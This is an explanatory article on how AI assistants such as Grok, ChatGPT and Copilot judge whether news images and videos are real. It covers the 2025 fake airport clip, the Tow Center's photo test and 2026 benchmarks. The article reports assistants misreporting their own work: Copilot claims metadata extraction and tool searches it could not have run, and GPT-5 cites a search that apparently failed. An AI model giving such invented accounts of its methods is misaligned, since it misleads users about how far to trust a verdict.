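# Asking AI assistants whether images and videos are real: what goes wrong

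## What an assistant does when asked whether a picture is real

An AI assistant is a general chat system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, that answers questions about text, images and often video. Many people now use these systems to check pictures and clips that reach them as news. They upload the item, or tag Grok in a reply on the social network X, and ask something like "Is this real?" *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives those words as a typical verification request. Verification requests made up 17.8% of the paper's sample of requests to Grok from March to May 2025. The habit has grown while technology platforms have been cutting back on human fact-checkers, according to Dawn's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025).

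The assistant says that the picture is real, that it is fake, or that it is unsure. How useful that answer is depends on which question the assistant answered and where the answer came from, and the person asking seldom sees either.

### What "real" can mean

An AI-made picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire circulated after an arson attack in Golders Green, north London, in March 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several assistants about the picture, and Grok said it showed a real scene from the attack. Someone who types "is this real?" under a fake picture of a real event may be asking about the event or the image, and a one-word reply doesn't tell them which one it refers to.

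A picture can mislead as news in at least four ways. Two of them are that an AI generator may have produced the whole scene, or that someone may have edited a genuine photograph, where even a small change can be enough to mislead. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. One of the edited images is a storefront photograph with two parked vehicles removed, which somebody submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. The rest of the scene is nearly unchanged, and none of the 24 detection systems in the study both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

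Miscaptioned media are genuine footage presented as showing a different event, place or date. In June 2026, European fact-checkers dealt with posts that presented crowds of football fans as protests in Albania. Calling that footage "real" would be accurate but misleading. The same problem arises when someone passes off a scene from a video game or feature film as news. Such a scene may involve no AI generation, so a checker that looks only for traces of AI will clear it.

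Whether something was made with AI is only part of what fact-checkers have to settle. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) counts the fact-checks published by a network of organisations. Its *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that 210 of 1,361 fact-checks in the EU and Norway in June 2026, or 15%, concerned AI-made or AI-altered content. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026) puts the share for December 2025 at 16% (252 of 1,605), a record at the time. These totals cover written and spoken claims as well as pictures, so they don't show that 85% of misleading pictures are miscaptioned.

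*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels 10,174 images by whether the situation in the picture has factual support, regardless of how the picture was made. Its twelve error types include a wrong date, a wrong place and a scene presented as a different occurrence. Of the images labelled as supported, 2,073 are AI-made but depict situations documented in reference material. Knowing whether an image is synthetic therefore doesn't settle whether it is false. In the test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism sensibly asked seven chatbots whether each photograph was real, and then separately for its location, date and source.

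### Four routes to an answer

An assistant can decide whether a picture is real by judging its visible content, searching the web, checking for a watermark or signed metadata, repeating what people have already published, or combining these methods.

An assistant can always judge a picture by its content. The model converts the image into numbers and generates the text that its training makes likely given those numbers. No step measures whether a camera was ever present. The model can, however, pick up visible flaws and compare the scene with what it has learned about the world. Yu and colleagues give the example of a picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, classified it as fake, and its explanation cited irregular letters and flames and the fact that the sign survived the fire. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol classified the same picture as real,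 on the ground that the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire.

A visible impossibility is decent evidence that a picture is fake. The absence of flaws is much weaker evidence that it is genuine, since a good generator produces few of them. Looking also reveals little about date and place unless the frame happens to contain a landmark or a legible sign. Wang and colleagues put a number on how thin the resulting grounds are. Judging by eye alone, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 80% of the supported images and 72% of the refuted ones. Yet in only 3.67% of all cases did it give a right verdict together with sufficient grounds for it. (Another AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did the grading, and the researchers had generated most of the test images themselves, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

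They then gave the same model tools for searching the web, finding visually similar pictures online (reverse image search), opening source pages and comparing images. The verdict scores hardly changed, at 84% and 72%, but the share of cases with both a right verdict and sufficient grounds rose sharply to 50.49%. Search mostly improved the model's reasons, which is very useful to anyone willing to follow them up, but about half the cases still lacked a right verdict, sufficient grounds or both.

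Search is the natural way to catch miscaptioned media. If a copy of the picture was online two years ago, it does not show this morning's explosion, which examining the pixels could not have established. A new picture may have no earlier copy, so an empty result proves nothing. News reports can also confirm that an event took place without confirming that a particular image shows it, as in the Golders Green case. Wang and colleagues warn that material about the same person or place may concern a different activity or year. When they removed their own trained model's ability to open pages and compare pictures, its share of well-grounded correct answers fell from 52% to 46%; removing web search lowered it to 36%.

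A watermark check examines an item's provenance, the record of where it came from, rather than its appearance. Some generators put a hidden signal into their output, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, and some software attaches signed metadata called Content Credentials. Checking for these can work much better than visual inspection. In Yu and colleagues' collection, 15 of the 24 systems accepted as real a fake historical photograph of a baby seat hanging outside a car, and 16 accepted a fake aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica. Fact-checkers had found SynthID in both.

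A positive result is therefore strong evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered the file. It does not show how much the tool altered or whether the event occurred. A negative result means very little, because many generators leave no mark that the checker can read, and a screenshot does not keep the original's metadata. Which images an assistant can recognise has also depended on which company owns it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Gemini recognised Google's own images in five tests out of five, even with the visible watermark removed. At the time, OpenAI and xAI did not claim that ChatGPT and Grok could recognise images made by their own companies' tools.

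The remaining method is to repeat a verdict that people have reached, either in a fact-checking article or in one of X's Community Notes, which users write and rate to add context to posts. Michigan Public (2025) reported on an analysis of posts about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, in which Grok drew on Community Notes when users asked it for a fact-check. This made its answers more consistent, although it still contradicted itself. Repeating a verdict lets an assistant pass on what people learned from checks it generally doesn't do itself, such as ringing the photographer. But in the first hours after an event, there may be no verdict to repeat. Since February 2026, Full Fact has been putting questions to assistants just before it publishes its own articles, partly to see what difference publication makes.

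An assistant may also borrow an answer without searching. Many of the fakes in Yu and colleagues' collection come from fact-checking sites (131 of the 600 from Lead Stories alone), and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have encountered some of the images before. A correct answer may therefore come from memory rather than from examining the picture.

The person asking usually cannot tell which of these routes produced the answer, and answers can vary widely within a single product. *Gemini's AI image detector only scratches the surface. That's not good enough*, a CNET article from November 2025, describes testing Gemini with an AI-made picture of a cat lying on a Monopoly board. Gemini on the writer's phone instantly identified the picture as AI-made with a SynthID check. The newly released Gemini 3 gave a detailed analysis of why it was AI-made. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which users got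 by choosing "Fast", guessed that it was a real photograph because of its detail and realism.

An assistant's explanation reveals less than one might hope about how it reached its answer. Yu and colleagues used two versions of 126 fakes: the post as it circulated and a crop showing only the picture. GPT-5.6-sol called one post about a train "fake", citing the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. With the watermark cropped away, it accepted the same scene as plausible news footage. Read alone, either explanation sounds like the result of an inspection. Across the eight general-purpose models in the study, cropping lowered the share of fakes detected by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Detection fell by 44.8 points on the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, and rose by about one point on the 35 where it removed neither.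 The crops also changed the size of the picture, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the surroundings, but the pattern is hard to explain unless much of the detection depended on them.

Assistants do not often disclose that they cannot detect AI-generated content. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT disclosed this in 2.5% of cases, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

### Scoring the verdicts

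Two kinds of mistake are possible, and a single percentage can hide one of them. Fake recall is the share of synthetic items that a system correctly calls synthetic. Real recall is the share of genuine items that it correctly calls genuine. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (fake recall + real recall) / 2

Suppose 100 clips circulate after an earthquake, 10 synthetic and 90 genuine. One system calls all of them real, while another tries to tell them apart but mislabels some of each kind.

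| | Calls everything real | Tries to discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips called synthetic | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Genuine clips called genuine | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Fake recall | 0% | 80% |
| Real recall | 100% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |

The system that never looks at a clip gets the most verdicts right, and it would get even more right if only one clip in 100 were synthetic. Under balanced accuracy, always giving the majority answer is no longer an advantage, and the system scores 50%, the same as coin-flipping. GPT-5.5 scored much like this system on crisis videos. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, measured its fake recall at 2.9 to 4.4%, its real recall above 99.2%, and its balanced accuracy at about 51%.

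Newer models do better on still images, but they still miss fakes far more often than they flag genuine pictures. In Yu and colleagues' test of October 2026, GPT-5.6-sol caught 40.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.72% of the genuine photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 69.39%. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60.0% and wrongly flagged 1.57%, for a balanced accuracy of 79.22%. Both scored above the 58% average of the ten purpose-built visual detectors, while the eight general-purpose models averaged 73%. The models had no web search and little or no room for step-by-step reasoning, so a full assistant might do better. But well over half of the genuine photographs came from two broadcasters' websites, and professional press pictures may be easier to accept as real than shaky phone footage.

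A person cannot judge from balanced accuracy alone how far to trust a particular verdict, because that also depends on how common fakes are among the pictures people ask about. If 10 images in 100 are synthetic, then at GPT-5.6-sol's error rates a verdict of "fake" is right about 72% of the time and a verdict of "real" about 94%, compared with 90% for calling every image real. If half the images are synthetic, "fake" is right about 96% of the time and "real" only about 62%. People presumably ask about pictures they already doubt, so the 62% figure may well be more relevant than the 94%.

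This creates three risks. First, an assistant may give a wrong verdict with no sign of doubt, even about a picture it generated. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported such a case for the news agency AFP, involving a fabricated photograph of a Philippine lawmaker. Second, someone may manipulate the assistant by tampering with the picture, by planting material where the assistant searches, or by changing how its owner has programmed it, a danger that experts raised in Dawn's article. Third, when very many people depend on the same few companies' systems, one error reaches all of them at once, and a second opinion may repeat it. In Yu and colleagues' study, at least six of the eight general-purpose models accepted the same 220 of the 600 fakes as real. These risks can be checked against the cases that follow, beginning with a fake video of an airport from June 2025.

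## The fake airport video of June 2025: one clip, hundreds of conflicting answers

War broke out between Israel and Iran on 13 June 2025, three months after X began letting users tag the chatbot Grok in any thread. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American policy group, studied what happened when people asked Grok about footage of the war.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) draws on posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. The researchers collected about 450,000 posts with Meltwater, a social media monitoring tool, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pick out those connected with the conflict. Its instructions were broad, covering indirect signs such as references to Hezbollah or Hamas as well as direct mentions of strikes, and it selected nearly 130,000 posts. The researchers then used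 topic modelling, a statistical method, to group these posts by theme. The largest theme, misinformation and verification, made up nearly 50% of the conflict posts. A Euronews report on the study, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot struggled to fact-check Israel-Iran war, report says* (Jones, 2025), puts the share at around a third, but DFRLab's own figure is nearly 50%.

Both shares are well above the 17.8% that Bobek and colleagues found in the spring, although that study sorted requests by purpose and DFRLab sorted replies by theme. The gap is large enough to suggest that people use Grok for fact-checking far more during a war than on an ordinary day.

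To assess accuracy, which these totals don't measure, the researchers read Grok's replies to a few viral posts, especially one with an AI-generated clip of a wrecked airport.

### 312 replies about one clip

The 14-second clip looks like drone footage of planes parked beside a ruined terminal, with narration in Azeri and the label "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. It reached 6.8 million views on X. The uploader insisted that it was real and challenged other users to check it with Grok, then tagged Grok in the replies. Grok called the video "likely fabricated". Users went on to tag Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times.

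Human fact-checkers found good evidence that the clip was fake. AAP FactCheck, in *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict* (2025), used reverse image search to trace it to an Instagram post of 27 May, more than two weeks before the war. Newschecker, in *Viral video claiming to show Tel Aviv airport in ruins* (2025), found the same post and noticed that the account's Arabic biography mentioned artificial intelligence. Newschecker also ran the clip through two AI-detection tools, which gave scores of 83% and 95% for it being AI-made. Full Fact compared the scene with Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport and found that the layout did not match. The clip also showed skyscrapers close to the runway, while the real airport is some distance from the city.

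Grok's replies contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of them said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure is 34% if it includes replies that accepted the damage as real but placed it at another airport. Some replies named Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some cited on-screen text reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the clip contains no such text.

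Jones quotes two of the replies. According to one, the clip "likely shows real damage" at Ben Gurion from a missile that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, fired on 4 May. According to the other, it likely shows Mehrabad airport in Tehran after Israeli air strikes on 13 June. The Instagram date rules out the Tehran story and any Iranian strike in June. It doesn't rule out the Houthi story, because the clip was uploaded after 4 May, so someone would have had to compare the buildings to reject that one.

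### Why the same question got different answers

DFRLab recorded the replies without testing why they diverged, but the way such systems work suggests an explanation.

An assistant normally writes each reply from scratch. At every step, the language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The video likely", the model gives a 35% chance to a continuation about real damage and 65% to one about fabrication. About a third of the replies will then say the damage is likely real, and each reply will go on to give reasons that fit its opening. The person asking sees only one reply, worded as a finding. The uncertainty becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of replies, as DFRLab did.

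Turning down the randomness helps less than one might expect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked models whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-made, using the setting that makes answers most repeatable. They later repeated the identical test on four of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers and GPT-5.4 changed 11.6%. (The second run came 15 days after the first, so updates by the providers may account for some of this.)

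They also varied the four labelled example pictures that each model saw before it started. Over six runs, the 19 models changed their answer at least once on an average of 25.7% of the portraits, a figure that includes the random variation. Judging faces is a much narrower task than judging war footage, but the result shows that strong models can be unstable too. GPT-5.6-sol scored 92.8% in the main run, better than the average for adults in their twenties, but fell to 84.5% with one set of examples.

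The material Grok worked from on X also varied. One person may ask "is this real?" while another asks "which airport is this?", already assuming that the airport exists. The thread also grows as people argue, and according to Bobek and colleagues, Grok draws on live discussion on the platform. The uploader's caption had already given a place and a cause before anyone asked. In Yu and colleagues' cropping experiment, verdicts shifted once the text around a picture was removed, which gives some reason to think that this context matters.

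DFRLab says the invented text contributed to the wrong identifications, with Grok naming Beirut because it had "read" Beirut. The model may instead have already settled on Beirut as it wrote, which made a sign naming the city a likely next detail. We can't tell from the replies alone which happened.

### True news, wrong verdict

Real events made Grok's wrong answers more plausible. A Houthi missile had landed near Ben Gurion's main terminal in early May, and the airport was closed in mid-June, as AAP FactCheck noted. Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency was reporting that Iranian strikes had hit the airport, a claim still unverified when Euronews (2025) covered the fakes. A search for Ben Gurion and missiles would have returned plenty of material, much of it accurate, but none of it would have shown that this clip was genuine.

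DFRLab's second example is clearer because the news coverage Grok relied on was accurate. Another AI-made video showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. In several replies, Grok said the video appeared real, based on coverage of the war from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek. As with the Golders Green picture, Grok had in effect judged the event rather than the footage.

News of an attack raises the odds that the clip is genuine only if genuine footage increases by a larger factor than fakes do. An attack produces genuine footage, but it also gives people a reason to make fakes and an audience ready to share them. If both increase tenfold, the odds for any one clip stay the same. To judge the clip, a checker needs something that ties the footage to the event, such as a matching street, a known photographer or a second view of the same explosion.

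Jones reports further cases from Euronews' own fact-checking unit. Grok accepted three more AI-made videos as authentic and linked them to attacks on Iran's Arak nuclear plant, the port of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute in Israel. It also misidentified genuine footage, describing festival-goers in France as Israelis fleeing at the Taba crossing into Egypt, and an explosion in Malaysia as an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv.

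A fake video can appear before the real event that makes it believable. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) is about a different clip of Ben Gurion under attack, probably AI-made, which was on Facebook by 8 March 2026. Ten days later, falling missile debris badly damaged three private jets at the airport. When an X account posted the clip as news in August, anyone who searched for damage at Ben Gurion could have found a true report about the jets.

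### What the Community Note changed

X does not record when a note becomes visible, so DFRLab worked from screenshots of the airport post. The earliest screenshot showing a note is from 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and used it in 67 replies as evidence that the video was inauthentic.

By 2:40, people had worked out that the video was fake and said so in a note that Grok could read. The video itself had not changed since 2:38, but Grok's answers became more accurate. Some replies still described the footage as apparently real while the note was displayed, which is what one would expect if Grok generates each reply independently and the note only makes a correct answer more likely.

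The improvement came too late for people who had already asked. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that Grok's median response time was 59 seconds for requests made in January and February 2026. When X displayed a note on a post, it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 5.7% of those posts had a note before anyone asked Grok.

### Choosing the answer that suits

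Michigan Public quotes one Grok reply that "the video likely shows real damage" and another that it was "likely not authentic". People could quote whichever reply fit what they wanted to believe about whether Iran had wrecked the airport. Because Grok answers in public, a partisan doesn't have to ask it anything and can scroll down to find a suitable reply and take a screenshot, which leaves out the other 311 replies.

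A partisan can also get the desired answer by asking repeatedly. If each request had an independent 31% chance of producing an affirmation, five requests would produce at least one about 84% of the time. Replies in a shared thread won't be fully independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the partisan needs just one success and can discard the failures. This also makes the uploader's challenge look less reckless. Inviting people to check lends a post some credibility, and although the first reply went against the uploader, dozens of later ones did not.

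People use Grok in arguments. Bobek and colleagues classed 12.5% of the requests they sorted as "debate", which includes challenging someone's view and looking for supporting arguments. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) collected 50 replies that used Grok in correcting a false claim. Those users were right, since independent fact-checkers had already found every one of the claims false. But someone with a wrong verdict from Grok could use it in the same way.

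An honest user can make some use of the inconsistency by asking the same question three times. If each answer has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and again assuming independence, the three answers would conflict about two times in three, which is a good reason to stop trusting any of them. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a system that makes the same mistake every time will also give matching answers.

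### Where Grok was steady

Grok was consistent about another claim. On 13 June, a post that drew over four million views claimed that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's fact-checks of the claim, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify it. That was reasonable, but it would have been much more informative to tell users that the author had made the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke.

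Grok may have been steadier on the Qaani story because fewer plausible cues, such as a blue tick or a recent missile strike, pointed to the wrong answer. The lack of footage seems a weaker explanation, because Grok also contradicted itself over whether two X accounts with official-sounding names belonged to the Iranian state, and those questions involved no footage either. Both accounts had the blue tick that X now sells to subscribers. Three examples are far too few to establish that such cues make Grok waver.

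The study covers one assistant over four days, and the researchers looked closely at only a few viral posts. Such posts attract attention partly because they are hard to judge, so the 31% is not a reliable estimate of Grok's general error rate. The study also doesn't show how other assistants would have done over hundreds of requests. The American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, asked three of them similar questions. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from this war, but then attributed it to other military operations. Anthropic's Claude said that it could not confirm whether the material was authentic.

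Wack and Warren's data offer a broader but indirect measure of how often Grok contradicts itself. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts in their main sample, and their figures imply that 233 of these received both. That is about 1%, but most of the posts received only one such verdict, so a conflict was impossible. At most 4,530 received more than one, so the rate among those is at least 5%. The sample also contains only a tenth of the matching requests, so it misses many repeats. About nine in ten of the answers concerned a factual claim and only 5% the authenticity of an image or video, so the rate for clips could be quite different. Grok has also contradicted itself about later clips. In 2026, Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* described Grok calling one AI-made Iranian video both fabricated and real, and BOOM's *AI Fails & Newsroom Narratives*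 describes another viral clip that Grok placed in Iran, Pakistan and Kabul.

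## Ten news photographs and seven chatbots: genuine pictures called fake

When Grok was wrong about the airport clip, it mostly accepted a fake as real. The opposite mistake, calling a genuine picture fake, casts doubt on the photographer's work and sometimes on the event itself. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested chatbots for this mistake using ten photographs known to be genuine. Photojournalists had taken them at the kind of news events that attract misinformation, and reputable outlets had published them.

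The "seven chatbots" include ChatGPT twice, with o4-mini-high and with GPT-5 Thinking, which the researchers added after its release in August. The others were Perplexity, Grok (an older version than Grok 4), Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. An answer counted as fully correct if it gave the right place, date and photographer. Columbia Journalism Review reports 14 such answers from 280 queries, or 5%. The total works out at four queries per photograph for each model. If some of the four asked only whether the photograph was real, they could not have met the standard, and 5% understates the chatbots' accuracy. But even if all four were counted as a single attempt, the score would be only 14 out of 70, or 20%. GPT-5 did best, at just over a quarter.

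Every model also called at least one of the photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. Sometimes a model called the downloaded file AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the other way round. Ten photographs are too few for a precise error rate. The set also contained no fakes, so the test could not detect the opposite mistake of calling a fake real. NewsGuard found that the same companies' products often make that mistake on synthetic video.

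Newer models make this mistake much less often when they judge from the image alone, as the October 2026 test by Yu, Zhang and colleagues showed. In the Tow Center's test, however, searching contributed to the errors.

### Matching a picture, or describing it

Reverse image search tools such as Google's and TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and look for that fingerprint among the images in their database, so they don't need to recognise what the picture shows. When a news site has run the photograph, the match leads to a page that often has a caption and a credit, which can establish the place, date and photographer.

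Most of the chatbots instead described the photograph in words, turned the description into search terms, read the results and tried again with better terms. A description leaves out nearly everything that makes a photograph unique. With its Deep Research mode on, o4-mini-high mistook a picture of a wrecked kitchen in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake for one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. As Columbia Journalism Review points out, "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. It presumably fits thousands of other pictures too, though each would have a different fingerprint.

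The method can work when the details are distinctive. An Associated Press photograph by Alberto Saiz shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's Pro Search picked out southern European stonework, muddy brown water and a car number plate whose format suggested Spain. It connected these clues to the Valencia floods, then searched for photographers who had covered them and found Saiz. This was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity got right.

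Grok's Deep Research started from much the same clues, but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, then settled on floods in Venice, Italy, because the other clues looked European. The steps after the first were reasonable, but people wear Venice Beach shirts all over the world. One is about as likely to turn up in a flooded street in Valencia as in Venice, so the shirt should hardly have affected the answer. A number plate is much better evidence, because most cars stay in the country that registered them.

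A model that gets the location wrong tends to get the date and photographer wrong too, because it then looks for those of the wrong event. Across the test, the models did best on location, worse on date and worst on photographer. Misidentifying a person has a similar effect. Most of the models correctly placed a May 2025 photograph of Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican but mistook him for Francis or sometimes Benedict XVI, so they gave the wrong date and photographer. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on far more pictures of the earlier popes.

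### From "I found no copy" to "it is fake"

Poor searching also helps explain why the chatbots called genuine photographs fake. They often justified the verdict by wrongly claiming that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, saying that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it with any reputable outlet or agency and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real.

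This argument depends on the premises that the press would have published the picture if it were genuine and that the search would have found it if the press had published it. The first premise is reasonable for a striking scene from a war, and it was true here, but the second was false.

The more reliably a search finds published photographs, the more strongly an empty result suggests that a picture is fake. Suppose that a picture is as likely to be genuine as fake, and that the press has published all the genuine pictures and none of the fakes. If the search finds 95% of published photographs, a picture it doesn't find is about 95% likely to be fake. If the search finds only 20%, it comes back empty for 80% of the genuine pictures as well as for all the fakes, so an empty result raises the probability of a fake only from 50% to about 56%.

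It isn't clear that GPT-5 had run a thorough reverse search at all. On some questions it supplied addresses of pages that contained the exact photograph, so it apparently could match images some of the time. But chatbots are unreliable reporters of their own methods, and Copilot's report on a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar was plainly invented. Copilot claimed to have:

- extracted the file's EXIF metadata, the details that a camera stores with a picture
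- run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex
- used Shadow Finder, a tool from the investigative group Bellingcat
- searched the records of the US Copyright Office

The researchers had uploaded a screenshot, which contained no EXIF metadata. Copilot concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

The most likely explanation is that verification reports usually list the tools used, so a model generating a plausible report will list some too, whether or not the system has run any. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that when things went really wrong, the model was falling back on being "a linguistic engine". A wrong answer with a long list of methods is worse than one without, because the list gives the reader a reason to stop checking. A reader can check a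 claimed match by asking for the page's address and opening it, but the only way to check a claim that a search found nothing is to repeat the search.

The tone of an answer was also little help in judging whether it was correct. The chatbots often hedged when they correctly called a photograph real, and they gave some wrong answers with complete confidence. Turning on Deep Research or extended thinking made them answer more often, but the extra answers weren't reliably correct.

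### Clues for people who can check them

Bellingcat, which works largely from publicly available material, got more encouraging results when it asked only where a photo was taken. In June 2025 it tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photos, from every continent, and compared them with Google Lens. The best was o4-mini-high. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) says a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Lens and all the others did worse than it.

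Bellingcat repeated the test in August with 24 models, leaving out five photos that its first article had published. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, reposted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Google's AI Mode came first this time. It was the only model to place a photo of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. Most of the older models had got the country right but chose Scheveningen, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier, not among dunes. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro chose a beach in France. Most models invented an answer at some point, and even AI Mode was sometimes confidently wrong.

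The two organisations' tests rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. Bellingcat's June winner, o4-mini-high, was the Tow Center's worst model at recognising genuine photographs. GPT-5 did better than o4-mini-high at tracing press photographs and considerably worse at locating holiday photos. The tasks may require different abilities, which would explain the difference. A private holiday photo has no published copy to find, so the model has to reason from plants, buildings and road signs. A press photograph has a published copy, which GPT-5's occasional image matching would help it find. Describing a model as "good at analysing images" is therefore too vague to recommend it as a checking tool.

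Reasoning from the scene is also where fact-checkers could most use help, because reverse image search has nothing to match when a witness posts a new picture. Most of the Tow Center's models could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, uses the models to interpret details he might not notice immediately. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, quoted in Willison (2025), compared the improvement since 2023 to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. The work is the same but faster, and someone still has to check the result.

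Checking is easier if the model can identify the clue it relied on. Georgia Tech researchers built GeoRC, a benchmark, with top players of GeoGuessr, a game of placing street-level photographs on a map. The models were nearly as good as the best players at finding the place but struggled to explain their reasoning. The world champion, Radu Casapu, told Spain from Portugal in one picture by its flat, wide signposts, which an investigator can look up. An investigator has much less to check when a model names the right country but gives a muddled explanation. Caulfield thinks a model's reasoning is useful mainly for leads that can be checked, and he warns that people without expertise can't tell when the model is making things up.

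### Systems that search, in 2026

The Tow Center's results are more than a year old. Assistants have since become better at searching, but they still don't always search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don’t They?* reports that ChatGPT denied the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after the American raid of January 2026. Wired attributed this to the model's training cutoff. The Tow Center objected that a cutoff would have made the answers out of date every time, but some were current.

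Two benchmarks from 2026 show how well models do when they search extensively. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced EVID-Bench, a set of 222 manipulated videos. Professional editors made most of them by cutting, reordering or splicing real footage, for example so that a victim's retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack. The researchers made the rest by swapping faces, altering objects or inserting AI-made segments. They kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not spot just by watching.

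Each model examined sampled frames, chose details that were probably authentic and searched the web for related videos. It compared what it found with the original, then decided whether it had explained the manipulation or should search again. Every video contained three to five false points. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, identified 61.43% of the points and found all of them in 43.24% of the videos. The task is also hard for people. On a subset of 54 videos, three researchers with video-editing experience, who could also search, identified 57.50% of the points and found all of them in 37.04% of the videos.

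GPT-5.5's scores varied widely around its average. It found 88% of the points when editors had placed real footage in a false context, and 99% when they had used footage from elsewhere to exaggerate or play down an event. On the three kinds of AI-made manipulation, it found between 11% and 17%. A search can turn up the original of spliced footage, but not of an AI-made segment, because none exists. The models often noticed that something had been added, but mistook it for footage from another real video.

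Yu, Yang and colleagues also tested three models on 60 authentic videos. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly flagged 5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 16.7%. False alarms were more common in product reviews and scenes of daily life, where routine cuts may have looked suspicious.

Some of the errors resembled those the Tow Center found. Models focused on brand names and slogans that had nothing to do with the manipulation, much as Grok had focused on the shirt, and their follow-up searches kept pursuing the same wrong idea. They also stopped too early, treating the source video as if finding it explained what the editor had changed. Allowing more than six rounds of searching didn't help, because irrelevant results then misled the models.

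Contrary to the lesson of the Moroccan kitchen, searching by text found more of the videos' sources than image matching did. Google Lens recovered only 26% of the sources, even with 16 frames from each video and up to 160 result pages, while text search recovered 60% from at most six candidate videos. A likely reason is that image search engines index few of the frames in a video, while words can lead to other footage of the same event. Image matching suits photographs that newspapers have run, but searching by description seems to work better for video.

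The other benchmark, published by Wang and colleagues in October 2026, tests whether models can tell if the situation in an image has factual support. Its test set has 377 supported and 1,150 refuted images. The researchers blocked fact-checking websites, so the models had to find evidence for themselves. The table compares each model's verdicts with and without search and image-matching tools.

| Model | Supported images accepted: by eye | With tools | Refuted images rejected: by eye | With tools |
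|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72% | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 30% | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 56% | 51% | 81% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before special training | 79% | 51% | 52% | 93% |

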